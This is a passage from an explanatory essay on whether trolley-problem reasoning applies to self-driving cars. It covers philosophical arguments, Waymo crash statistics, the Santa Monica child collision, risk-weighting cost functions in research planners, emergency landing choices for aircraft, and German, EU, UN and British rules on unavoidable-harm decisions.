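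A better version of the argument concerns risk. Nyholm and Smids hold that reasoning about risks is a different kind of thing from reasoning about certain outcomes. Keeling answers with the standard model of decisions under risk, in which the car chooses the action with the highest value of

Σ cr(ωᵢ) × u(xᵢ)

Each ωᵢ is a way the world might be, such as one in which a pedestrian steps out. cr(ωᵢ) is the car's degree of belief in that possibility, xᵢ is the outcome of the action in that case, and u(xᵢ) is the moral value of that outcome. Trolley cases help to settle u but have no bearing on the degrees of belief, which depend on what the car can detect. Keeling argues that calculating expected value is pointless until somebody has decided what is valuable.

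In the motorcyclist's case, suppose that he will survive if the car brakes, but there is a probability *p* that he will slide into three pedestrians and kill them. Braking then leads to 3*p* expected deaths, while ramming him kills one person for certain. If killing a person is no worse than letting one die, ramming is better whenever *p* is above one third. If killing is twice as bad, *p* must be above two thirds. At a 50 per cent chance, ramming is therefore better on the first view and braking on the second, even though the car has the same information in both cases. A designer has to choose between these values, and trolley cases are one way of thinking about the choice.

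This reply works for the value of outcomes, but it assumes that a 1 per cent chance of killing someone is exactly one hundredth as bad as killing him. Some people would deny this, for example because they think a person has a complaint if others expose him to serious danger for their own convenience, even if he escapes unhurt. Keeling's model can accommodate this view, because he defines outcomes broadly enough to include the fact that somebody was put at risk. But a standard trolley case involves no risk, so it cannot show how bad it is to impose one. The reply therefore only partly answers Himmelreich's worry that principles for cases with known outcomes may give no guidance when outcomes are uncertain.

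### Principles that a car cannot follow

According to the Impossible Deliberation Argument, cars cannot reason from principles drawn from trolley cases, because their software learns from data instead of following explicit rules. Keeling accepts this objection against one use of the cases, which is to write collision algorithms. These algorithms take a description of a dilemma and return the permitted actions. In one by the philosopher Derek Leben, the car compares everyone's chances of survival and picks the action that is best for whoever is worst off.

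Suppose, with invented figures, that staying in the lane gives the passenger a 95 per cent chance of survival and a pedestrian 30 per cent, while swerving gives the passenger 40 per cent and the pedestrian 90 per cent. A car that maximises the lowest chance of survival swerves, because that raises it from 30 to 40 per cent. Keeling objects that a real car may not know how many people the crash will involve, let alone each person's chance of surviving it. He considers this objection decisive against such algorithms, but he may be conceding too much, since a planner with a hand-written cost function can compare uncertain estimates by explicit rules.

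Keeling's positive proposal relies on a distinction, drawn from debates about utilitarianism, between what makes an act right and how someone should make decisions. A utilitarian believes that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, but may still think that people should not go through life calculating well-being, because they would do more good by being grateful and kind. Similarly, trolley cases can help to explain what makes a car's behaviour right without specifying how the car should make decisions. Engineers, philosophers and others affected can then use that explanation when they consider the ethical consequences of technical choices.

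He gives Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm as an example. The principle permits turning the trolley away from five people, because the turn itself saves them and the death of the one person on the side track does nothing to help. It forbids killing the heavy man in the footbridge case, because his body has to stop the trolley, which makes harming him a means of saving the others.

Keeling does not explain how engineers would use this principle, but a test team could run thousands of simulated emergencies and look for any in which the car drove into one person to stop a danger to others, as in the motorcyclist case. The car would not need to understand Kamm's work, and its makers could correct its training if it failed. The reply succeeds if the principle is used this way, although trolley cases then have a smaller role than some of their users hoped for.

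### What the public will accept

In the Wrong Question Argument, Himmelreich grants that trolley cases are relevant to morality but argues that the values in a car's software are a political matter and need broad acceptance.

Keeling agrees that broad acceptance is necessary but sees no reason why moral arguments should prevent it. The best arguments for making theft and murder crimes are partly moral, and most people accept those laws. He also denies that acceptance is enough. If the software's values depended only on what people wanted, a procedure would have to combine everybody's rankings of the possible policies into a single ranking for society, and that ranking would be right by definition. Keeling objects that if the public favoured an immoral policy, there would still be a moral reason to reject it.

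Keeling is right that public opinion cannot be the only test. His comparison with theft and murder is weaker, because almost everyone agrees that those are wrong, while people who have thought hard about the difference between killing and letting die still disagree about whether it matters. Moral arguments belong in the public debate about cars, but finding one convincing does not give a manufacturer the right to impose it on other road users. Keeling accepts that the problem is partly political.

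### "No, but yes"

Keeling's examples count as evidence only if our judgments about them are reliable. The philosopher Peter Königs doubts that they are. He answers "No, but yes" to the question of whether the trolley problem is relevant to self-driving cars.

Königs sees the trolley problem as a paradox, because people judge the switch and footbridge cases differently although at first sight there is no difference between them that should matter. An optimistic solution would be a principle that explains these verdicts and is plausible in itself. Königs agrees with Keeling that such a principle would probably apply to cars too, even though crashes involve many other considerations. But philosophers have looked for one for decades, and no proposal has convinced most of them.

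He also points to an experiment by the psychologist Joshua Greene, in which most people thought it permissible to use a switch to drop the heavy man through a trapdoor onto the track. Königs finds it very hard to believe that this differs morally from pushing him. Kamm thinks that toppling the man with a button is as wrong as pushing him, so people do not always agree even on the verdicts.

Königs therefore prefers a pessimistic solution, which is to give up our verdicts about trolley cases instead of explaining them. The cases then provide no direct guidance for cars, but we can still learn something about method from them. If our verdicts about trolley cases respond to things that do not matter, our verdicts about very similar car dilemmas probably do too, and we should ignore them or give them much less weight. He would start from more general judgements. For example, it is worse to kill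 many people than a few, and people in cars should not push risks onto cyclists and pedestrians, who have chosen a way of travelling that endangers others less. It also seems more acceptable to kill somebody taking part in traffic than somebody sitting at a pavement café.

Königs doubts that people judge trolley cases badly because the cases are so simple, or that they would do better with realistic crashes. Realistic crashes add risk and the reactions of other drivers, and people are notoriously bad at reasoning about risk. He also says that even if general judgements only summarise many verdicts about cases, bad verdicts about sacrificing one person for others would do them little damage, because very few of the cases involve such a sacrifice.

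The failure to find a principle is not very strong evidence by itself. English speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks. The trapdoor result is more troubling because the verdict there seems to depend on something irrelevant.

The general judgements also conflict. In the truck example from Nyholm and Smids, killing fewer people means driving onto the pavement and hitting the elderly pedestrian, while protecting pedestrians from the risks of driving means staying on the road. It is hard to see how anyone could decide which judgement should prevail without thinking about such cases. Königs admits that applying general principles takes skill, and part of that skill is probably judging cases. His argument is a good reason to distrust a confident verdict about a single dilemma, but probably not to stop considering dilemmas.

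### A thousand cases a year

People in the car industry often reply that such dilemmas don't come up. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn’t the AV Industry Care About the “Trolley Problem”?* quotes Andrew Chatham, an engineer on Google's cars, who said they had never had to pick between a pushchair and a grandmother. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said that such questions never arise for human drivers and won't arise for self-driving cars.

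Freewheeling answers with a calculation that it credits to Samuel Schwartz. On some estimates, people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case arose once in every 12 billion miles, there would be

12,000,000,000,000 ÷ 12,000,000,000 = 1,000 cases a year

The distance is a rough estimate, but the rate is only an assumption, because nobody has measured it. The answer is directly proportional to the rate.

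| Supposed rate | Cases a year in 12 trillion miles |
|---|---|
| One in 1.2 billion miles | 10,000 |
| One in 12 billion miles | 1,000 |
| One in 120 billion miles | 100 |
| One in 1.2 trillion miles | 10 |

The calculation shows that an event too rare for any one driver to expect can still happen regularly across the world. But it starts from an assumed rate of trolley cases, so it is not evidence that they happen.

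The rate also depends on what counts as a case. Freewheeling counts any driving situation that forces an ethically relevant choice between harms. Its writer remembers a rabbit running in front of the family car one winter. His father ran over it because braking on the ice might have killed them both. On this definition, many drivers have met a trolley case, and the estimate of one case in 12 billion miles is far too low.

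In a strict dilemma, the car cannot avoid seriously hurting someone but can still determine who is hurt. Far more often, a car shifts risk, making harm slightly more likely for one person and slightly less likely for another, and usually nobody gets hurt. The father's choice was of this second kind for the people in the car, since braking might not have harmed them at all.

### What the crash records show

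The largest published record comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer causing serious injury or death.

Independent researchers have reached a conclusion similar to that of the company's own comparisons. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers. It warns that the result may not apply to other companies or new places. In IIHS's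 *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, likewise describes the cars as safer "on a limited scale".

Neither record has a column for dilemmas, but the types of crash give some clues. A car that faced the Moral Machine's choice between pedestrians and a barrier would hit one or the other. Waymo lists seven crashes that injured a pedestrian in all its driverless miles, and two single-vehicle crashes that injured anyone. It lists no single-vehicle crash in which an airbag went off, while human drivers would have had about 54. So there is no sign that these cars have endangered their passengers by hitting barriers to avoid pedestrians.

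Crash speeds also suggest that such dilemmas are rare, since a stationary car cannot steer into one person to avoid another, and a slow one can usually stop about as easily as it can swerve. Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 736 crashes from July 2021 to December 2024 involving cars that could drive themselves, some of which had a safety driver on board. The automated car was standing still in 429 of the crashes and was the striking vehicle in only 68. It was travelling at 25 mph or more in only 39.

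This evidence suggests that strict dilemmas are rare, but it isn't enough to establish how rare. Suppose that none occurred in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. By a common statistical rule, if nothing has happened in *N* miles, one can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below 3/*N*. That limit is about one case in 90 million miles, which would still allow more than 130,000 cases a year over 12 trillion miles. At Schwartz's supposed rate of 1,000 cases a year worldwide, one would expect about 0.02 of a case in the whole Waymo record, so finding none would be little evidence against that rate.

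The miles also underrepresent driving at higher speeds, where a car is most likely to have room to swerve but not to stop. Waymo leaves freeways out of its comparison with human drivers, and only 11 of the 736 crashes involved an automated car travelling at 45 mph or more.

### A child in Santa Monica

A collision in January 2026 shows how little choice a car may have. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and drove away empty. It turned into a street where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one, went round the front of it and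 ran across the road from behind a large SUV. The Waymo car was doing 17 mph. It braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost at once in its lane. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo said the car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the child (Santa Monica Next, *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School*, 2026). Police said she had crossed outside the crosswalk and away from the crossing guard (Axios, *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, 2026). According to Axios, Waymo also said its vehicle had performed exactly as planned, which is close to what Lin meant by a pre-scripted accident.

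There was no passenger to sacrifice. The formulas from the discussion of Himmelreich suggest that the car could not have avoided the girl by steering, either left into the queue, where other people were sitting, or right towards the kerb she was running to. At 17 mph on a dry road, a car needs about 3.6 metres to stop and about 5.4 metres to move 2 metres sideways, so if this car was too close to stop, it was also too close to steer around her. On the published facts, this was not a strict dilemma, and braking was the right response once she appeared.

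The more useful question is how fast the car should have been going before that. Its speed was well below the 25 mph limit, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. Braking distance is proportional to the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes more distance (17² − 6² = 253 units) than stopping completely from 15 mph (15² = 225 units). If Waymo's figures are right, a car doing 15 mph that began braking equally hard at the same distance from the girl would have stopped before reaching her.

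The federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), will also investigate whether the car was appropriately cautious so close to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians nearby, according to *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). It will also look at how Waymo's cars are meant to behave around schools in general.

### Shifting risk in ordinary traffic

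Choosing a speed outside a school distributes risk and inconvenience among children, passengers and the people in the cars behind. Crash records can miss such choices even when somebody gets hurt. If a car brakes for a pedestrian and is hit from behind, Teoh and colleagues do not classify the crash as involving a pedestrian, because no vehicle touched one. But braking protected the pedestrian and put the car's passengers and the people behind at greater risk.

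Some of Waymo's cars may have been hit from behind because they braked to protect someone else, but the published totals do not show how many. Waymo reports roughly 180 crashes in which someone was hurt, and 88 of them were front-to-rear collisions. Those 88 are 48 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had, compared with a 93 per cent reduction in crashes that injured pedestrians. In the earlier data that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo's car was usually the one in front.

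The scale argument is more convincing for choices of this kind, because we know they occur. In an invented example, a large fleet passes cyclists a billion times a year. Leaving an extra half metre on each pass lowers the cyclist's chance of injury by one in 10 million and raises the chance of an injury in an oncoming car by the same amount. Over a year, the extra half metre would spare 100 cyclists from injury and injure 100 people in oncoming cars.

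## How driving software, aircraft software and the law settle the choice

Whoever programs that fleet has to choose a passing distance, and counting injuries will not determine what it should be. Engineers make such choices by setting the numbers in a cost function, and legislators and courts limit which numbers they may use.

### Putting a price on each risk

Goodall recommends replacing trolley cases with risk management, an approach that comes from fields such as nuclear power. If a reactor has a 0.01 per cent chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people, the expected loss is one life, and the operator can compare that with the cost of making the reactor safer. A car's planner can likewise compare paths by their expected harm.

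Goodall takes an example from a 2015 Google patent. A car has stopped behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and it could see better from the left lane. The patent lists what might go wrong if the car moves there, and multiplies each event's magnitude by its probability to get a penalty. A vehicle hitting the car from behind has a magnitude of 10,000 and a probability of 0.03 per cent, so its penalty is 3. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, so its penalty is 1. If the car is planning to turn right, getting into the wrong lane for the turn has a penalty of 50.

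These figures are only illustrations, but they imply an ethical judgement that nobody had to state. A planner using them would accept up to a 1 in 2,000 chance of hitting a pedestrian to avoid spoiling its right turn, because 100,000 ÷ 2,000 = 50.

Official values justify more caution. At the time, the US Department of Transportation recommended spending up to $9.4 million to prevent one death and valuing a traveller's time at $13.30 an hour. Delaying one passenger by ten seconds therefore costs about four cents, which is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a death by more than about 1 in 250 million.

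The method always recommends some action, while strict rules can conflict or produce bad results. One proposal would have a car avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. Goodall objects that such a car might accelerate for a 1 per cent chance of avoiding a collision with another vehicle, even when braking would have made the collision mild. He also values the method because investigators can retrace its calculation after a crash. In practice they can retrace it only as far as the probabilities, which usually come from a prediction model that learned from data.

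Plain expected harm also makes the penalty for a death proportional to its probability. But rescuers don't stop digging for trapped miners once the rescue has cost more than $9.4 million, and Goodall suggests that the penalty should rise faster than the probability. A planner built this way would spread a risk thinly over many people rather than concentrate it on one.

### Between a lorry and a cyclist

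Another Google patent describes a car in the middle lane of a freeway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The car in the middle moves closer to the small car to reduce the overall danger. Goodall points out that over millions of miles this would give truck drivers slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, without anyone's consent. At a forum recorded in the National Academy of Engineering's *The Ethics of Automation* (2018), Lin described a harder version, in which a car has to pass between a school bus that may be full of children and a cyclist who has no protection.

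In this example, which uses invented numbers, a car with one passenger is passing a cyclist on its right, with a lorry in the lane to its left. An injury to the cyclist has a severity of 50. If the car touches the lorry, the passenger's injury has a severity of 10, and the lorry driver's risk is small enough to ignore. The table shows the number of injuries in 100 million such passes, multiplied by their severity.

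| Position of the car | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Larger share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | 12 × 50 = 600 | 10 × 10 = 100 | 700 | 600 | 500 |
| 20 cm nearer the lorry | 10 × 50 = 500 | 30 × 10 = 300 | 800 | 500 | 200 |
| 40 cm nearer the lorry | 9 × 50 = 450 | 55 × 10 = 550 | 1,000 | 550 | 100 |

A planner that minimizes total harm stays in the middle of the lane. One that minimizes harm to whoever is worst off moves 20 cm. One that makes the shares of harm as equal as possible moves 40 cm.

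Each rule has an awkward consequence. Minimizing the total leaves the cyclist with six times the passenger's expected harm, although the car created most of the danger. Compared with the 20 cm position, equal shares adds 250 units to the passenger's expected harm to reduce the cyclist's by 50. Taken alone, it would even rank a position with 900 units for each person above one with 450 and 550. Protecting the worst-off avoids that result, but it would allow any increase in the passenger's harm, up to the cyclist's level, for a tiny reduction in the cyclist's.

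The car could also wait behind the cyclist until the lorry has gone. This would probably be safer for both people, so all three rules would favour it, and it would delay the car by only a few seconds. Many choices between two people on the road are partly choices between safety and time, so how much a designer values saving time determines how often the car has to choose between people.

### A planner with five principles

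*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), from the Technical University of Munich, combines these three rules with two others in working software. The planner generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each one poses to every road user, discards the unacceptable paths and chooses the best-scoring path from the rest.

Risk here is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts where other road users will go. The harm is a number between 0 and 1, which the researchers fitted to American crash records, and it depends mainly on how abruptly a collision changes a person's speed. For road user A colliding with B, that change is

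Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by only 0.6. The formula therefore assigns the cyclist far more harm without anyone having decided to favour cyclists. The model leaves out age, gender and damage to property.

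The planner combines the risks in one cost:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk to everyone involved, so keeping it low fits the principle of minimizing total harm. J_E is the average difference in risk between any two people, so keeping it low spreads risk more equally. J_M is based on the greatest harm anyone could suffer on that path, however unlikely. The weights *w* set how much each principle counts.

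J_M protects the worst-off differently from the rule in the lane example. In that example, an injury to the cyclist has a severity of 50 in all three positions, so J_M would be the same for each and would not help the car choose. It would favour driving more slowly, since that makes the worst possible collision less severe.

J_R gives less weight to the safety of people who are responsible for the danger. The reduction depends on whether they have broken a traffic rule, how heavy their vehicle is and whether they had room to avoid the collision. Geisslinger and colleagues never allow it to reach 100 per cent, because the planner would then ignore that person's safety entirely. The published formula for J_R should divide the sum of the reductions by the number of road users, as J_B does. Without that division, a planner that followed the formula literally in heavy traffic could rate a manoeuvre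 as better because it endangers a rule-breaker, which Geisslinger and colleagues say must never happen.

The last principle is a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a cyclist would exceed the limit, the car has to stay behind. When every path exceeds it, the planner leaves out comfort and progress and minimizes only J_risk. A strict dilemma would be such a case. The planner has no special routine for it, so the weights used in ordinary driving also determine who bears the danger in an emergency.

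The researchers ran the planner through 2,000 simulated scenarios from city streets, country roads and motorways. They compared it with a selfish planner that minimized only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they examined the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one did, while the car's own risk was about the same. The simulated collisions gave weaker support for the ethical planner. It caused about as much harm to other road users overall as the selfish planner did, though there were few collisions to compare.

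The simulated traffic did not react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test. They gave the other principles equal weights only as an illustration and did not propose a maximum acceptable risk. They want society to choose these numbers, which engineers would then put into the planner.

Kirchmair and Paulo criticized this design in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they objected that the design takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The lane example shows such a conflict. Adding the principles together always produces a decision, but when they conflict, the decision depends on weights that don't come from any of the principles.

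### Later planners

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, applied three of the Munich principles (average risk, equality and greatest possible harm) to a car that learns by trial and error. They trained it to earn as much reward as it could while keeping an ethical penalty below a fixed limit, rather than simply subtracting the penalty from the reward. Dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, so they replayed those moments more often during training.

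The researchers trained the car on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded in American cities and tested it on 75 others. At the strictest limit, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 for the ethical version, 0.099 for a selfish version that limited only its own risk, and 0.398 for a version trained with no limit on risk. Results varied widely from scene to scene. The ethical version also faced less risk itself than the selfish one (0.029 against 0.041), but at the loosest limit the selfish version protected itself slightly better. In one scene, the version trained with no limit on risk tried to squeeze past a cyclist on a busy two-way road, while the ethical version stayed behind.

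Even the ordinary reward contained ethical choices. Li and Okhrin subtracted 10 points for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or leaving the road. Before they added the ethical cost, the penalty for driving off the road was therefore the same as for hitting a pedestrian.

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that a planner should also estimate the danger as other people would see it. A car cutting in from a driver's blind spot may have calculated that it will fit, but the driver doesn't know that. The team simulated 683 scenarios with a planner that could consider its own risk, the risk to others, or the average of the two. Compared with considering only its own risk, using the average raised the planner's own risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The planner did worst overall when it ignored its own risk, because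 it put itself in considerable danger without consistently making others much safer than using the average did.

These percentages measure estimated risk rather than actual injuries. The other vehicles again did not react, and the researchers set by hand how well other drivers could predict the car. They also criticize the Munich planner for ignoring differences in how badly a collision hurts each party. This criticism is mistaken because the formula for Δv depends on mass, but their point about what each driver can see still holds.

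All three planners are research software tested only in simulation. Companies that run driverless taxis do not publish their cost functions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the taxis follow any of these rules.

### Choosing where an aircraft comes down

Software already in service can land an aircraft in an emergency, but it chooses between runways. Garmin's Autoland, which American regulators first approved in 2020, is for light aircraft whose pilot can no longer fly. It compares nearby airports by distance, fuel, weather, terrain and runway length, then flies to one, lands and stops. FLYING Magazine's *How Will Self-Flying Aircraft Make Ethical Choices?* noted that a human still had to turn it on, but it can also start by itself. It did so in December 2025, when a King Air lost cabin pressure over Colorado and made the first Autoland landing in a real emergency. Garmin's public descriptions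 of how Autoland picks an airport do not mention people on the ground. The software rarely needs to consider them, because an aircraft with a working engine can normally reach a runway.

Engine failure is closer to the situation of Foot's pilot. Another Garmin system, Smart Glide, sets the best gliding speed and steers towards an airport within reach. The software leaves the landing to the pilot, along with the hardest choice, which is where to land if no airport is close enough and the pilot has to find a field or road.

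Researchers have worked on that choice mostly for drones. A common estimate of the danger at a landing site is

expected deaths = crash area × people per square metre × probability that a person in that area dies

Suppose 100 children are playing on a 5,000 square metre school field, a density of 0.02 people per square metre. If the aircraft sweeps across 500 square metres and half the people there die, the expected number of deaths is 0.02 × 500 × 0.5 = 5. If the software instead uses a yearly average of 0.0002 people per square metre, which is low because the field is usually empty, it will calculate 0.05 expected deaths and rate the field a hundred times safer than it is at that moment.

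Census maps are limited because they record where people live, not where they are at a given time. Pedro Di Donato and Ella Atkins at the University of Michigan proposed adding mobile-phone data to estimate how many people are in a place. NASA's experimental Safe2Ditch system for small drones starts with a list of suitable crash sites and flies towards the best one it can reach. It checks the site with a camera on the way down and diverts to another if it detects movement. Because it looks for a site without people, it needs no rule for choosing between two occupied sites.

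The computer scientist Michael Fisher gives the example of a damaged pilotless aircraft that can reach a car park next to a school full of children, a field full of animals or an empty road. Its software ranks human life above animal life and animal life above property, so it chooses the road. FLYING Magazine adds that a school bus might then appear on the road. The ranking works when one site is clearly empty but does not help if there are people at every site. An aircraft that followed it strictly would also kill a whole herd to avoid the slightest chance of hitting one person.

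Developers who spoke to FLYING Magazine expected such choices to be rarer in the air than on the road. Jonathan Lovegren of Wisk Aero, which is developing pilotless air taxis, said that its aircraft would follow fixed rules and that a person on the ground would supervise each flight. Luuk van Dijk, who founded the flight-software company Daedalean, said that a machine can keep an emergency plan ready throughout a flight, whereas a human crew starts a checklist after something fails. An aircraft that always stays within gliding distance of an empty field, for example, may never have to choose between occupied ones. European drone rules similarly require operators of riskier flights to assess how many people live or gather beneath the route before they receive permission to fly.

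### German law

German lawyers were discussing a driver's choice of victim half a century before Foot. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) quotes a case that the jurist Josef Kohler published in 1915. A car cannot stop in time, and there are people ahead, to the left and to the right. Kohler asked whether the law could punish the driver for steering into one of them. Courts can excuse a person after an emergency without approving of what he did, but a rule for driverless cars has to state beforehand what they should do. Kirchmair thinks Germany's official ethics commission overlooked this difference when it treated a similar case from criminal law as the trolley problem.

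In February 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that authorised in advance the shooting down of hijacked airliners. Parliament had passed the law after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner that was about to be used as a weapon. The court held that the state would be treating the innocent passengers and crew as mere objects in an operation to save others, which would violate their human dignity and their right to life. It rejected the argument that they would soon die anyway, because the constitution protects a life however little of it remains.

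The court saw no such violation in shooting down a pilotless aircraft, or one carrying only the attackers. It still struck down the whole provision because the constitution did not allow the armed forces to use military weapons for this purpose. It did not decide whether a pilot who fired anyway would deserve punishment.

Kirchmair considers hijacked aircraft fundamentally different and of little help with cars, although the ruling might seem to forbid a car from killing its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. Caution about the comparison is reasonable because the air force would be aiming at particular people, while a car maker writes its software before anyone knows who will be in the car or in front of it. A rule that slightly lowers everyone's risk in advance treats nobody as an object. However, the difference is less reassuring if the rule requires a car to drive its occupants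 into a wall whenever this saves two other people.

The federal transport ministry's ethics commission published 20 rules for automated driving in 2017. Under these rules, designers must prevent dilemmas wherever possible and put human life before animals and property. The commission considers a choice between one human life and another too dependent on the situation to be standardized, or to be programmed in a way that is ethically beyond question. When an accident is unavoidable, the software must not distinguish between people by age, gender or physical or mental condition.

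The commission also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but added that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. It tried to reconcile these statements by saying that such programming can be in everyone's interest if it lowers each person's risk equally, before anyone knows who the victims will be. This condition is difficult to meet, because a car that always protects the larger group will favour people who travel in groups over people who usually walk or cycle alone.

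Under the rules, people who take part in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who do not. A car that followed this principle would not swerve into somebody at a pavement café to save its passengers. The rules do not require a car to sacrifice its passengers for a pedestrian.

Germany's 2021 Act on Autonomous Driving turned some of this into law. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, the act requires an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the system cannot avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it must consider the importance of each and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid harm to human life, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

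The act leaves out the commission's ban on offsetting victims. The law firm CMS notes in *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany* that the act does not explicitly prohibit "quantitative assessments", so a maker may arguably count lives. The act also contains no rule about occupants and other road users. Kirchmair criticizes it for leaving dilemmas largely unregulated. He argues that the state has a duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights and cannot leave such decisions to car makers or owners. The act is still the basis of German law on driverless vehicles, although the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) describes the whole framework as "still in flux".

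A ban on weighing personal characteristics does not guarantee equal treatment. Hölzer points out that sensors detect small objects less reliably, so a car may detect a child later than an adult. The car could then hit children more often even if its planning software gives children and adults the same weight.

### European, UN and British rules

The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles repeat the ban on weighing personal characteristics and also forbid giving people outside the vehicle less protection than those inside it. A maker therefore cannot put its passengers first, the approach the Mercedes representative had suggested in Paris, though the rules do not require it to put them last.

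UN rules are more specific about what a car should do. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver looks away but stays ready to take over. Hölzer explains that such a car may swerve to avoid a collision only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users, does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, and does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

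Hölzer concludes that braking should be the default in every crash scenario, including for driverless cars, until software can reliably predict the results of swerving. He works for Mercedes-Benz on the ethics of automated driving, although he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate. His main argument is that swerving has uncertain results, because a car that leaves its lane may encounter people it has not detected, and one that leaves the road may roll over or lose its grip. He also argues that most trolley-like situations would begin with somebody breaking a traffic rule, and that it is wrong to shift the danger to people who obeyed it. This last argument is weaker when the danger begins with a fault in the car itself.

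A UN working party has since drafted a broader regulation that also covers driverless vehicles, with a vote planned for June 2026. It relies less on instructions for particular manoeuvres. Makers would have to present a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk) and keep monitoring the vehicle on the road.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write a statement of safety principles. These must aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for the roads to be safer overall because of them. The act has no rule for unavoidable harm or for sacrificing occupants. A car could meet the standard by having fewer crashes, whatever it did in the few that remained. Regulators might also apply the standard to emergencies by asking what a careful and competent driver would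 have done. Such a driver brakes in time and stays off the pavement, but the driving test does not require a willingness to die for a stranger.

### Whether the rules avoid the dilemma

Two cases show how much these rules decide. In the first, two pedestrians step into the road and a car cannot stop in time. It could steer onto the pavement, where it would hit one person.

Under Regulation 157, the car must brake in its lane, since swerving would cause another collision. The German commission's rules also favour braking, because the person on the pavement has no part in the danger, and a careful and competent driver would probably brake too. The German act is less clear, since its duty to reduce harm could favour hitting one person instead of two, but Hölzer reads it as allowing a swerve only when the car can predict the result well enough. The European rules do not specify how to choose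 between the pedestrians.

Suppose there is a wall beside the road instead of a person, and hitting it would injure the car's only passenger. Regulation 157 allows the swerve if it is at least as safe for the occupants and other road users as braking. If this means that nobody may be worse off, the car must brake even if hitting the wall would only break the passenger's wrist. If it means at least as safe on balance, the car may swerve and break the passenger's wrist to save the two pedestrians. Choosing between these readings is much like choosing between the rules in the lane example, and the condition does not settle it. The German act does not mention occupants, and the European rules only prevent the maker from ranking the passenger above the pedestrians.

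The rule "brake and stay in your lane" answers the dilemma, even though it looks like a way to avoid choosing a victim. It leaves the danger with whoever is in front of the car, even if there are five of them and swerving would injure one. That may well be the best policy, because it is predictable, protects people who have kept out of the road and does not depend on the car counting pedestrians correctly. But people who think numbers should decide will consider it the wrong answer.

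The bans on using age and gender also settle part of the choice, though today's cars could hardly use such features anyway, since they cannot reliably detect them. The laws give much less guidance on the numbers that a planner uses on every journey. Geisslinger and colleagues left three weights and a maximum acceptable risk for society to choose, and these laws set none of them.

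## What answers to hypothetical dilemmas measure

If society is to choose the weights in a planner's cost function, someone has to find out what people want. Researchers have mostly done this by asking people about imaginary crashes. A person's answer might reflect what they think is right, what they would pay for, how they would steer in an emergency, or how the researcher presented the question.

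### Approving of a car and buying one

Bonnefon and colleagues ran their six surveys in 2015 on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each survey had between 182 and 451 participants, who received 25 cents apiece and were not necessarily representative of the US population.

In the first survey, 76 per cent of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Participants also rated the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimize casualties). The median answer was 85. In the second survey, only 23 per cent approved of killing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians the car could save.

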